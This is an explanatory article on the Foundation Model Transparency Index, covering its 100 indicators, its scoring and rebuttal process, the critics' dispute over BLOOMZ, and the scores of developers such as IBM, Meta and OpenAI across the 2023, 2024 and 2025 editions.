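# The Foundation Model Transparency Index

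## What the index scores and how it differs from a model card

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies from 0 to 100 on how much they tell the public about what went into their main AI model, what it can do, what risks it carries and how people use it. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama, that a company trains on broad data and that it or others then adapt to many uses. Researchers led by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. They score each developer (usually a company, but sometimes a collaboration in the early editions) only on its flagship model, the one that stands out for the resources behind it, its capabilities and its impact on society.

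Developers had ways of describing their work before the index existed. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets," in which the creators of a dataset would record why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what uses it suits. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that does something similar for a model and is released with it. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a card can cover a model's purpose, training data, test results, intended use, limitations and possible biases. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards with their major releases. These are much longer and deal mostly with safety tests and safeguards.

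All of these are the developer's own account. Except where recent disclosure laws apply, the developer chooses which subjects to cover and how much to write about each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares how two of OpenAI's system cards cover the company's response to people who misuse its models. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI described its human reviewers, automated classifiers and escalating penalties, from a warning to a ban. The researchers found far less in the later o3 card, and quote only a remark that the model can refuse to call its image tool on a suspect prompt. A company can drop a subject this way from one card to the next, and readers have no standard list to check the card against.

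Most developers on Hugging Face seem to fill in little of their model cards. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started from 2.9 million public model records and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used an open-source tool to sort each model's documentation into fixed, machine-readable fields. On average, the tool found content for 19.51% of the model-card fields (median 16.67%), and no model exceeded 50%. Only about 39% of the models had an entry for their datasets.

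An automated count like this is probably too low, since the tool may miss limitations that a developer discusses in ordinary prose. Manual reviews have produced mixed results. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), for which researchers inspected cards by hand, reports that about 81% of models had none of the expected information under "Model Details". In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a study of 100 cards, more than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% had anything on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. The choice of cards presumably explains much of the gap between these figures, but both studies show that readers can't rely on a card to include a particular fact.

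### The same 100 questions for every developer

Developers choose which subjects their model cards cover, but outsiders choose the questions in the index. These questions draw a good deal on older forms of documentation, and the launch post, *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), names model cards and datasheets among the sources. The outsiders put the same questions to every developer, score the answers, and add up the scores. Leaving a subject out of a model card only makes the card shorter, whereas a developer that leaves it out of the index's answers gets a zero for it.

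Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, drew up 100 of these questions, which they call indicators. There are 32 "upstream" indicators on the resources that go into building a model, 33 on the model itself and 35 "downstream" indicators on its distribution and use. Within these domains the indicators fall into 23 subdomains. The list served for the first two editions; the team rewrote most of it for 2025 but kept the three domains. For each indicator the team asks whether the developer has made the answer to some question public, for example:

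| Subdomain | Number of indicators | Questions the developer should have answered in public |
|---|---|---|
| Data (upstream) | 10 | How large is the training data? What is its license status? |
| Data labor (upstream) | 7 | What do the people who create or label the data earn? |
| Compute (upstream) | 7 | How much computation did it take to build the model? |
| Risks (model) | 7 | How did the model do in tests for deliberate misuse, such as fraud? |
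| Usage policy (downstream) | 5 | How does the developer enforce its rules on use? |
| Impact (downstream) | 7 | What share of the applications built on the model belongs to each market sector? |

Each question comes with notes on what a developer must do to earn the point, and some are strict. For example, a developer has to report the amount of computation it used to at least one significant figure, as in 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). It also has to publish its misuse tests by the time it releases the model.

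Publishing a model card or system card earns a developer one of the index's 100 points, under an indicator called "centralized model documentation". The other 99 depend on what the developer has disclosed, there or elsewhere. In 2025, six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) got no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, although Wan and colleagues note that many of them publish a model card or technical report.

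### How the team arrives at a score

One of the original compute indicators, "hardware owner", concerns who owns the main machines the developer used to build the model. The owner may be the developer, a cloud provider such as Microsoft Azure, or a national supercomputing center. If there are several owners, the developer need only make a reasonable effort to describe the split.

Somebody first has to gather the information. In 2023 the researchers searched for it themselves, using only what developers had made public by September 15 of that year. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, asked the developers instead to write transparency reports, documents that answer all 100 indicators one by one. They wanted to stop worrying about what a web search had missed, and to give companies an opening to disclose something new. In 2025 seven companies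 wrote such reports. The team wrote the reports for six more, with the help of an AI agent that searched alongside the researchers. On average the agent turned up material that they had overlooked on 13 indicators per company and missed material that they had found on 8. It also brought back irrelevant finds, which the researchers had to weed out. (The agent ran on Claude 4, the very model on which the team was scoring Anthropic, but people did the scoring.)

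Two researchers then independently mark each indicator with a 1 or a 0. For the hardware owner, they look for an explicit statement in the developer's documentation, or an explicit pointer to one, and give no point for an answer that can only be inferred. Amazon got no point in 2023 for Titan Text, its flagship model, although few readers would have doubted that a company with one of the world's largest cloud businesses had trained it on its own machines. It also got no points for the other upstream indicators that year. By 2025 Amazon had stated that it used its own cluster, and it earned the point for "compute provider", the successor to this indicator. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure in 2024, but it gave no answer in 2025 and got no point.

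The two markers mostly agree. They gave the same mark in 85.2% of 1,000 cases in 2023 (10 developers times 100 indicators), in 85.3% of 1,400 cases in 2024 and in 89.4% of 1,300 cases in 2025, the last on the rewritten list, so the rise is not quite like for like. With only two possible marks, a good deal of agreement would come about by luck. For 2023 Bommasani and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

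κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The scorers' kappa was 0.67, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement. Their observed agreement was 0.852, which implies chance agreement of about 0.55, so they achieved about two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance.

The researchers scoring each company disagreed on about 15 indicators per company in 2023, and on between 10 and 11 in 2025. Often one researcher had overlooked something; otherwise they had interpreted the details of an indicator differently. They discuss each case until they agree on a score. The disagreements give an idea of how many points depend on interpretation, but they aren't errors in the final score. In 2023 OpenAI and Stability AI finished one point apart, which is too small a difference to read anything into.

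Next the company sees its marks and can contest them. A company that had lost the hardware-owner point in 2023 could regain it by showing the team a public statement from before the cutoff date. All ten companies replied that year, and eight contested an average of 8.75 marks each, gaining 1.25 points on average. Since 2024 the exchange has run over weeks of emails and video calls, and companies can add new information during it. In 2025 the average company clarified, corrected or added to its answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19. So a company that can spare staff for the exchange has a better chance of a high score. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the index is meant to measure transparency or to increase it, and the team wants it to do both.

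Finally, the team publishes the scores with a justification for each. Since 2024 it has also published the transparency reports, after the companies have checked them. The reports include answers that the team found useful but not sufficient for a point, so an outsider who disagrees with a particular score can see the answer it was based on.

### What a point stands for

The total score is the sum of 100 indicators, each scored 0 or 1. Every indicator counts equally, so naming the hardware owner earns as much as disclosing data workers' wages or an evaluation of misuse risks. The weight of a subject therefore depends on how many indicators the team happened to write about it. Stating that a model takes in text and produces text earns two points, because input and output are separate indicators, while disclosing the license status of all the training data earns one. Two companies with the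 same total may have disclosed different things, and a company can raise its score fastest by starting with the indicators that are easiest to satisfy.

The index also gives no partial credit. A developer that names the type of chip it used but not the number of chips scores zero for "compute hardware", the same as one that discloses nothing. Bommasani and colleagues accepted this loss of detail because yes-or-no questions leave less room for subjective marking.

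The index also has no "not applicable" mark, so a question that doesn't fit a developer still counts toward its score out of 100. The developer can usually earn the point by stating that the question doesn't apply. For example, a developer that built its model without partners gets the "third party partners" point if it states that it worked alone, and loses it if it doesn't say. This is reasonable when a short statement settles the question, but it works less well when a developer can't know the answer. A company that serves its model over its own interface can count its users, whereas one that lets anybody download the model mostly can't. *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* acknowledges that many of the indicators are easier to satisfy for closed models.

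The index generally awards points for disclosure, not good conduct. For example, a developer earns the privacy point by describing the steps it takes to address personal information in its training data, or by reporting that it takes none. Similarly, a developer that discloses very low wages still earns the wage point. Some indicators do reward an act, such as releasing the model's weights (the trained parameters) for others to use. But a developer can still score high despite poor practices, or low because it doesn't disclose its good ones.

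A point doesn't mean that a developer's statement is true. The researchers rely on what developers write about themselves and judge whether each statement is specific enough. They don't check wages against payrolls or compute figures against electricity bills, so a false statement would earn the point if it were specific enough.

### Who runs the index

The index's founding team came from Stanford, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A five-member board, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, advises on design and presentation.

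Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford center behind the index, and the institute it belongs to, have partnerships with several of the companies assessed, including Google and IBM. They state that these partnerships did not affect the scoring. Some readers will wonder about this because IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, though Google, the other partner they name, scored 41, almost exactly the average. The published justifications are a better safeguard than the team's assurance because anyone can check IBM's answers against the criteria.

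Kevin Klyman, a lead author on all three editions, joined Google in October 2025, two months before the third edition came out. The team reports that it had fixed all scores before then, that Klyman did no further work on the project, and that Rishi Bommasani, another lead author, independently reviewed his contributions. Bommasani declares no ties to any of the companies, but he was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the European Union's Code of Practice for developers of foundation models. The 2025 paper compares companies that signed the code with companies that did not, so on that point he was studying the reception of his own work. The team discloses this in a footnote.

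## The 2023 and 2024 editions and the objections of open-model researchers

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers scored ten developers on what they could find in public documents. The average was 37 out of 100. Meta came first with 54 for Llama 2, and Amazon came last with 12 for Titan Text. These are the points Bommasani and colleagues gave in each domain:

| Developer | Flagship model | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
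|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face | BLOOMZ | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Stability AI | Stable Diffusion 2 | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 6 | 15 | 19 | 40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 36 |
| Cohere | Command | 3 | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 25 |
| Inflection | Inflection-1 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
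| Amazon | Titan Text | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Upstream was the weakest domain by far. On average, developers earned under a quarter of its points, and three earned none. Among the larger subdomains, the lowest averages were for impact (11%), data labor (17%), compute (17%) and data (20%). No developer disclosed who created its training data, the data's copyright status, how many people its model affected, or which countries people used it in.

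Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, the three developers that let anyone download their models, took three of the top four places. Most of their lead came from the upstream domain, where they averaged 53% of the points, compared with 9% for the seven closed developers. OpenAI scored close to Stability AI overall despite earning less than half as many upstream points, mostly because it had published more about evaluations and risks.

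Of the 100 indicators, 82 were satisfied by at least one developer and 71 by two or more. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that most developers could disclose much more without serious harm to their business, since a competitor had already done so. That is plausible for something like a change log, but less convincing where the only developer to earn the point had little commercial interest to protect. Only Hugging Face earned points for naming its data sources, explaining how it had selected them, and saying who employed its data workers and where they lived, and its model, BLOOMZ, came from an open research collaboration.

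### The dispute over BLOOMZ

BigScience, a collaboration that Hugging Face led from May 2021 to May 2022, built the multilingual language model BLOOM and then trained it further to make BLOOMZ. Its members released the weights and the training data, so they might have expected a score higher than 53 on the index.

Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron criticized the index in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, published on October 26, 2023, in Lambert's newsletter and on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that develops open models. They rescored BLOOMZ at 87, and at 85 in a later revision. They acknowledged that all four had worked on the BLOOMZ project or belonged to institutions that had. Two members of the index team, Rishi Bommasani and Shayne Longpre, had also contributed to BLOOM.

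The critics say that the scorers overlooked some facts that should have earned points. BLOOMZ got no point for "hardware owner", although the critics say that the BLOOMZ paper names the owner and that the model's documentation links to the paper at the start. They inferred that scientific papers didn't count, which can't be right, because the papers on BLOOM and BLOOMZ are both on the list of documents that Bommasani and colleagues searched. Either the scorers missed the passage or they found it too vague. Hugging Face contested some of its marks before publication, but this one stayed at zero. If the critics have read the paper correctly, BLOOMZ's score is one point too low.

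The dispute over training data is more about which documentation should count. BigScience had documented a lot about the people behind BLOOM's data and the licenses on it, and the index team praised this work. But the team was scoring BLOOMZ, a further-trained version of BLOOM, and held that the documentation didn't cover the data added in that training. The critics answer that the BLOOMZ model card links to those details as well. It seems fair to ask for documentation of the model that people will use, although BLOOM might have been the better choice of flagship, as the critics also argue. They overstate their case when they write that the team marked BLOOMZ as not sharing details of its data, since it got six of the ten points for data, more than any other model.

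The critics also made mistakes in their first version. They wrote that BLOOMZ had lost points for not disclosing its workers' wages and locations, but the published scores show that it got both points. They also wrote that the index gave no credit for releasing weights. They later dropped the first claim and corrected the second, with an apology.

Their broader complaint is that the index grades commercial products. A company that sells access to a model can ban users, hear appeals and collect data on how people use it, while a research group that releases a model for download does none of this and sets out the permitted uses in a license. EleutherAI counts more than ten questions that don't apply to such a model, and at least seven points that BLOOMZ lost on matters its license covered. The scores partly support this complaint. On usage policy and model behavior policy, two subdomains with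 eight indicators in total, OpenAI got six points and BLOOMZ got one.

In correspondence that the critics quote, the index team replied that a developer that doesn't store or sell user data can get the relevant points by saying so. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim in advance everything somebody might ask about. The critics were right about the 2023 edition, because the BLOOMZ researchers had written their documentation before the questions existed. Their objection was much weaker once the questions were public.

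The objection still holds for the questions about impact, many of which the developer of a downloadable model can't answer. But these questions put BLOOMZ at little disadvantage in 2023. It got one of the seven impact points, and so did GPT-4, because OpenAI hadn't published its numbers either.

The critics' strongest objection concerns weights and data, which let outsiders test a developer's claims. They found that the index gives only three of its 100 points for these, one for releasing the weights and two for giving access to the training data. The index team replied that open weights help a developer with six indicators, including those on versioning and on retiring old models. But OpenAI got five of those six for GPT-4, whose weights it keeps secret. It also got three of the six points for basic facts about the model, two of them just for naming GPT-4's inputs and outputs. Bommasani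 and colleagues concede in the 2023 paper that the release of weights and data "may be significantly underweighted".

The critics also objected to awarding points for writing about risks, and compared this to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The comparison fits general descriptions of possible harms, but not test results, which give the public information about the particular model. BLOOMZ got none of the seven risk points, some of which were for publishing tests.

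### Would companies write for the score?

Lambert and the other critics predicted that companies would treat the 100 questions as a checklist. A rich company could hire people to produce a document for each item, whether or not anyone learned anything from it, and independent researchers would fall behind because they couldn't afford the staff. The critics called this "a mostly pay-to-win game". They thought the finding about the 82 indicators made the problem worse, because companies could see from it how high they could score by copying one another.

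The index team had anticipated some of these objections. In the 2023 paper, it warned that developers might collect easy points with minor disclosures or by explaining why they don't share something. In the journal version, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) added a passage headed "Uneven costs", where they acknowledge that companies with more lawyers and documentation staff are likely to score better and caution against making too much of any one company's results. This is close to the critics' point, though they don't mention the critics. Lambert, giving one side of a private conversation, also reports that Longpre admitted the method had flaws but said the team still preferred to do something about transparency.

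The second edition put the prediction to a test of sorts, because developers now wrote their own answers and knew the questions beforehand.

### The 2024 edition

The researchers kept the 100 indicators and the standard for awarding each point. They wrote to 19 developers over the winter, and 14 sent in transparency reports. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score rose 21 points in seven months, to 58. For 96 of the indicators, at least one developer now earned the point. No developer earned it for the other four, which all concern impact: market sectors, the number of people affected, usage reports and use by country.

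The top score was 85, for StarCoder, a model for writing computer code. It was developed by Hugging Face, the software company ServiceNow and BigCode, an open collaboration that the two companies support. The critics had given BLOOMZ the same score. StarCoder's result shows that an open research project can do very well on these questions when its developers answer them one by one. It doesn't prove the critics right about BLOOMZ, which is a different model with different documentation.

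Aleph Alpha, a German startup, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli one, came next. Amazon was second from the bottom with 41, and Adept, an American startup, was last with 33. These rankings are hard to reconcile with the "pay-to-win" objection. Adept's score also complicates the argument about weights. Anyone could download its model, Fuyu-8B, but Adept disclosed almost nothing about how the model was made and got only one of the 32 upstream points.

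Progress varied a great deal by topic:

| Subdomain | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model behavior policy | 23% | 69% |
| Usage policy | 44% | 57% |
| Compute | 17% | 51% |
| Data labor | 17% | 50% |
| Data | 20% | 34% |
| Impact | 11% | 15% |
| Data access | 20% | 7% |

The improvement in disclosure about compute looks genuine. Six companies gave new information about the amount of computation they had used, and four about energy. Writer, an American startup, reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitting the equivalent of 207 tons of carbon dioxide. Readers can check figures this detailed against each other. Writer gives the total as 910,000 chip-hours, but 1,024 chips running nonstop for 74 days would come to about 1.8 million. The chips may have been idle half the time, or one of the figures may be wrong.

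The rise in data labor scores means less than it seems to. StarCoder's developers, Microsoft and Mistral all stated that they had used no outside data labor, and the published percentages imply that each received all seven points in the subdomain. The other 11 developers averaged 36%, still about double the 2023 figure, but of the developers that reported using outside workers, only Stability AI disclosed what it paid them. A company with no outside workers has no such wages to disclose and deserves its points, but the public learns nothing from its answer about conditions at the companies that do use them. If the three had scored like the other 11, the overall average would have been only about one point lower.

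StarCoder's developers accounted for much of the transparency about data. They were the only developers to get points for describing the data's creators, its copyright and license status, or the personal information in it. Six of the 14 developers got two or fewer of the ten points for data.

The researchers attribute the fall in data access to legal risk, since a developer that opens its data may expose copyrighted, private or illegal material. That may well be why so few developers do it, but the fall itself is based on very few scores. The subdomain has only two indicators. Hugging Face and Stability AI got both points in 2023, and only StarCoder's developers did in 2024, when Stability AI had changed its flagship from Stable Diffusion 2 to Stable Video Diffusion. The number of developers also rose from 10 to 14, and the subdomain's percentage dropped by almost two thirds.

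### What lies behind the 21 points

Changes in which developers were scored explain about two points of the 21-point rise in the average score between the 2023 and 2024 editions. Cohere and Inflection left, and six developers joined. The eight that stayed had averaged about 39 in 2023, two points above the full group, and they gained 19 points on average. The newcomers averaged 57.5 in 2024, slightly less than the eight.

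New disclosures account for much more of the rise. The researchers counted 233 pieces of information that hadn't been public when the process began, or 16.6 per developer. These added 14.2 points to the average score, equal to about two thirds of the rise, though the comparison is rough because the 14.2 is an average over all 14 developers and six of them had no score in 2023. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new information accounted for about half of each company's total score.

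Without it, the average would have been about 44. Some of the remaining difference from 2023 must come from the change in membership, and some from documents that developers published in the meantime. Some may also come from information that was public all along but that the researchers missed, as the critics say happened with BLOOMZ. The scores don't show how much each factor contributed. Self-reporting also lowered some scores. In 2023 the researchers sometimes gave a point for a document that the company itself hadn't thought sufficient, but in 2024 they gave a zero wherever a company made no claim.

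In a sense, all the companies wrote for the score, since they were filling in the index team's questionnaire. Three developers entered the same model in both editions, and their gains ranged from 50 points for AI21 Labs to one for OpenAI. AI21 had no upstream points in 2023. In 2024 it got full marks for methods and six of the seven compute points, and it published its first model card for Jurassic-2. None of this changed the model, but outsiders learned how AI21 had built it and that building it had emitted 200 to 300 tons of carbon dioxide.

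The critics had specifically criticized the question of how to detect a model's output. They wrote that no reliable method existed for text and that companies would feel pressure to advertise methods that didn't work. OpenAI's single point came from this question, but it got the point by stating that it had withdrawn its detector because the tool was inaccurate.

Some disclosures were also padding. Asked about the people who had created its training data, AI21 wrote that most internet users are wealthy, young, male and from industrialized countries. It got no point for this answer, which revealed very little about Jurassic-2. The companies' choice of which questions to answer is better evidence for the critics' worry. Of the 14 developers, 12 described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them with examples, but only five got the point for testing for unintentional harm, such as bias,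 and four for testing for deliberate misuse. Bommasani and colleagues saw the same pattern in other subdomains, where developers tended to earn the points that took little effort and miss those that took more.

Some developers told the researchers that they couldn't disclose certain information because they didn't have it, for instance when their cloud provider hadn't given them energy figures. The critics had predicted this problem for anyone who rents computers. Several companies also asked unsuccessfully for a "not applicable" mark, much as the critics had for BLOOMZ.

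Wan and colleagues think the second edition affected companies more directly than the first, because companies set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. The 233 new items are good evidence of some effect. Companies might have published a few of them anyway, but they are very unlikely to have published so many in the same few months if nobody had asked.

The new procedure also gave developers more control over what the researchers scored. The team picked each flagship model in 2023, but developers picked their own in 2024, and the researchers admit they couldn't check the choices. A developer could have entered its best-documented model instead of its most important one. Five of the eight returning developers entered a different model from the year before. In most cases it was simply a newer one, but Hugging Face's 32-point gain comes from comparing two separate research projects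 with different partners. The other seven returning developers gained an average of 17 points. Microsoft, which was new to the index, entered Phi-2, a small open-weight model.

In 2024 developers could also avoid a score by not submitting a report, which had not been possible in 2023. Five of the 19 companies the team contacted sent no report: Cohere, Inflection, Databricks, xAI and the Chinese company 01.AI. Cohere and Inflection had scored 34 and 21 the year before, both below the average.

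## The 2025 edition: new indicators and lower scores

In 2025, unlike in 2024, Wan and colleagues scored some companies that sent no report. They contacted 23 companies, but only seven (30%) agreed to write one, compared with 74% the year before. One company that declined told them it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers then wrote reports for six companies they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia also declined but got no score.

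The team did not score nonprofit or academic developers, reasoning that their practices naturally differ from those of for-profit companies. The critics of the first edition had made a similar argument about BLOOMZ.

### The new questions

Wan and colleagues wrote 55 of the 100 indicators from scratch, adapted 36 by rewording, splitting or merging old ones, and kept nine unchanged. The index now has 34 upstream, 30 model and 36 downstream indicators. Many of the new ones cover subjects the first list barely touched, such as training data that a developer licenses from publishers, takes from its own users or generates with another model. Others are about the company itself, including how it organizes its staff and protects whistleblowers.

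Some of the adapted indicators are much stricter. The old capabilities indicator accepted any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. The team came to think that developers had earned points for useless answers, such as saying that a language model could do "text generation". A developer now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimized for in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's skills and behavior. Seven of the 13 companies did so. A developer that says outsiders can reproduce its tests must now publish the code and prompts.

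The team also merged some indicators that were easy to satisfy. Developers used to earn one point for disclosing a model's inputs and another for its outputs. Both are now part of a single indicator that also requires them to disclose the model's size, components and architecture.

Other changes make the questions easier to answer. For most kinds of training data, the team now asks only for the five largest sources. A developer that rents its computers and has no energy figures can get the point by saying so and naming the supplier that holds them, which addresses the complaint from the critics and several companies. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally gives the point as long as the developer is clear about the obligation.

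It is fairer to developers, but it means that they can now get a point for information that nobody has published. Writer got all five points for usage data, including the one for the amount of usage, although Wan and colleagues report that no company gave detailed statistics on this. Writer had said that it lacks such information from the businesses that deploy its models, which is presumably how it earned the point.

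The redesign did little to address the critics' strongest objection, that the index undervalues the release of weights and data. A developer still earns one point for releasing the weights. It earns a second for giving a third party access to the training data and a third for describing the data well enough for others to replicate it, the same total as before. Nathan Lambert, one of the critics, was an outside reviewer of the new indicators.

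### The scores

| Developer | Flagship model | Weights | Author of report | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 41 | 39 |
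| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | – | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | – | 14 |

The 2025 scores average 40.69. (In one passage of the preprint, Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but these are slips. Only 46 and 31 produce the average they report.)

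IBM got every upstream point and earned six points that no other company did. Almost all of its answers follow the format of the sample answers the team sent with the questions, so IBM was certainly writing for the score, but many of the answers are informative. It put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and only $2 million for the final pretraining run (pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training). Writer, the only other company to give a cost, estimated $7–8 million and attributed most of it to computing. IBM also published its results on a test of harmful outputs, but the figures that Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, an earlier version than the one they scored.

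Training data remains the most opaque subject. Eight of the 13 companies got none of the five points for data properties, which cover size, languages, subject matter, access and replication. The other five (Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer) disclosed the size of their data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, even though the press has reported on many licensing deals.

Nine companies disclosed whose computers they used, but only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation the final training run took, or how much energy and water it used. Ten companies gave no information about environmental impact. Meta reported 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for Llama 4 but gave no figures for energy or water. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have used the most computation are the ones whose developers disclose the least about it. IBM and Writer probably risked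 less by disclosing this information, since a rival learns little about the most advanced systems from a model that cost $10 million.

Companies also publish many test results that outsiders can't check. Twelve of the 13 companies released evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having already seen the questions.

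Companies disclosed less about risks. Nine listed the risks they had considered, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards work, but none published enough detail for others to reproduce it.

Model cards and technical reports fill few of these gaps. Six companies received no points for basic information about their models, and their model cards usually don't give a model's size or architecture. Wan and colleagues observe that a developer's documentation may state what goes into a model and what comes out without explaining the rest, so a score of zero here doesn't always mean that a company disclosed nothing.

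Companies did best on the downstream questions that concern customers directly. All 13 stated which uses they allow and prohibit. But on average they got only 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact, which includes the number of users and the largest government contracts.

Companies did relatively well on security, with eight describing how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study, which found that 11 of 16 companies that had made security commitments to the White House had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. The two groups of companies differ, but some of the information from the eight companies was first published through the index.

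### What the fall from 58 to 41 means

The team announced the results under the headline Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and mentioned in the text that the criteria had changed. The companies had changed as well, and this explains most of the fall. The averages below are simple arithmetic from the published scores:

| Group | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
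| All developers (14 in 2024, 13 in 2025) | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| The five that left after 2024 | 62.6 | – |
| The four newcomers | – | 21.5 |
| The seven that wrote their own report in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 |

The scores of the nine developers that stayed fell by about six points on average. The other 11 points of the overall drop came from changes in which developers were included, as five fairly high scorers left, including StarCoder's developers with 85, and four low scorers joined. None of the newcomers had written its own report.

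Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, stopped writing their own reports in 2025. The other seven scored about two points lower on average, but some scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. The other three each lost fewer than ten.

The new questions probably also lowered scores overall, despite the concessions on suppliers and data sources, because Wan and colleagues set out to raise the standard. They don't report how the 2024 answers would have scored on the 2025 list, but the change in questions could account for a drop of six points by itself. The averages are therefore weak evidence that the industry as a whole became more secretive.

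The answers of individual companies are better evidence, because some questions were the same or nearly so in both years:

| Developer | Subject | 2024 answer | 2025 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) | None |
| OpenAI | Compute provider | Microsoft Azure | None |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, but not how many chips |
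| Amazon | How it handles new versions | Numbered versions, with notice and time to migrate | States that it doesn't publish this for its Nova models |

AI21, which had the third-highest score, also stopped disclosing its computation, energy use and carbon emissions. When asked about environmental impact, it referred to its cloud providers' sustainability programs. Its answer on hardware became vaguer too. In 2024 it listed 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips, while in 2025 it reported using about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them Nvidia's.

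Meta's decline looks real as well. Its technical report for Llama 2 listed behaviors it was trying to prevent, such as helping with crimes and giving unqualified medical advice. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and the index team found no similar list elsewhere. Google published a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI.

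Mistral's loss of 37 points is harder to interpret. In 2024, the company entered Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and wrote its own report. In 2025, the team wrote the report and scored Mistral Medium 3, a closed model. Mistral's upstream score fell from 15 points to zero. Some of the overall drop reflects a real loss to the public, since people can't download the newer model. But the scores don show how much of it comes from a change in Mistral's openness and how much from its decision not to fill in the questionnaire.

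The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 43 in 2025, down from 54 in 2024 but still above their 2023 average of 36. Their order has almost reversed since 2023. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in this group to the bottom two, while AI21 rose from fifth to first.

By early December 2026 the team had not published a fourth edition, so no company yet has two scores on the new indicators. Other researchers have started to reuse the indicators. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of them to 41 releases or groups of releases from 17 families of language models, using documents found by August 29, 2026. It covers only pretraining, but it applies the same indicators to successive models, which avoids the main difficulty in comparing the index's 2024 and 2025 scores.

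### Comparing groups of companies

Wan and colleagues also compare the average scores of different kinds of companies. With only 13 companies, one unusual score can produce a large difference, and IBM's 95 is very unusual. These are the averages with and without it:

| Comparison | All 13 companies | Without IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Company wrote the report / index team wrote it | 54.1 / 25.0 | 47.3 / 25.0 |
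| Sells mainly to businesses / other companies | 68.0 / 28.6 | 59.0 / 28.6 |
| Open weights / closed weights | 50.0 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 34.9 |
| Signed the EU Code of Practice / did not | 45.0 / 33.8 | 37.9 / 33.8 |
| Based in the US / elsewhere | 43.0 / 35.5 | 36.5 / 35.5 |

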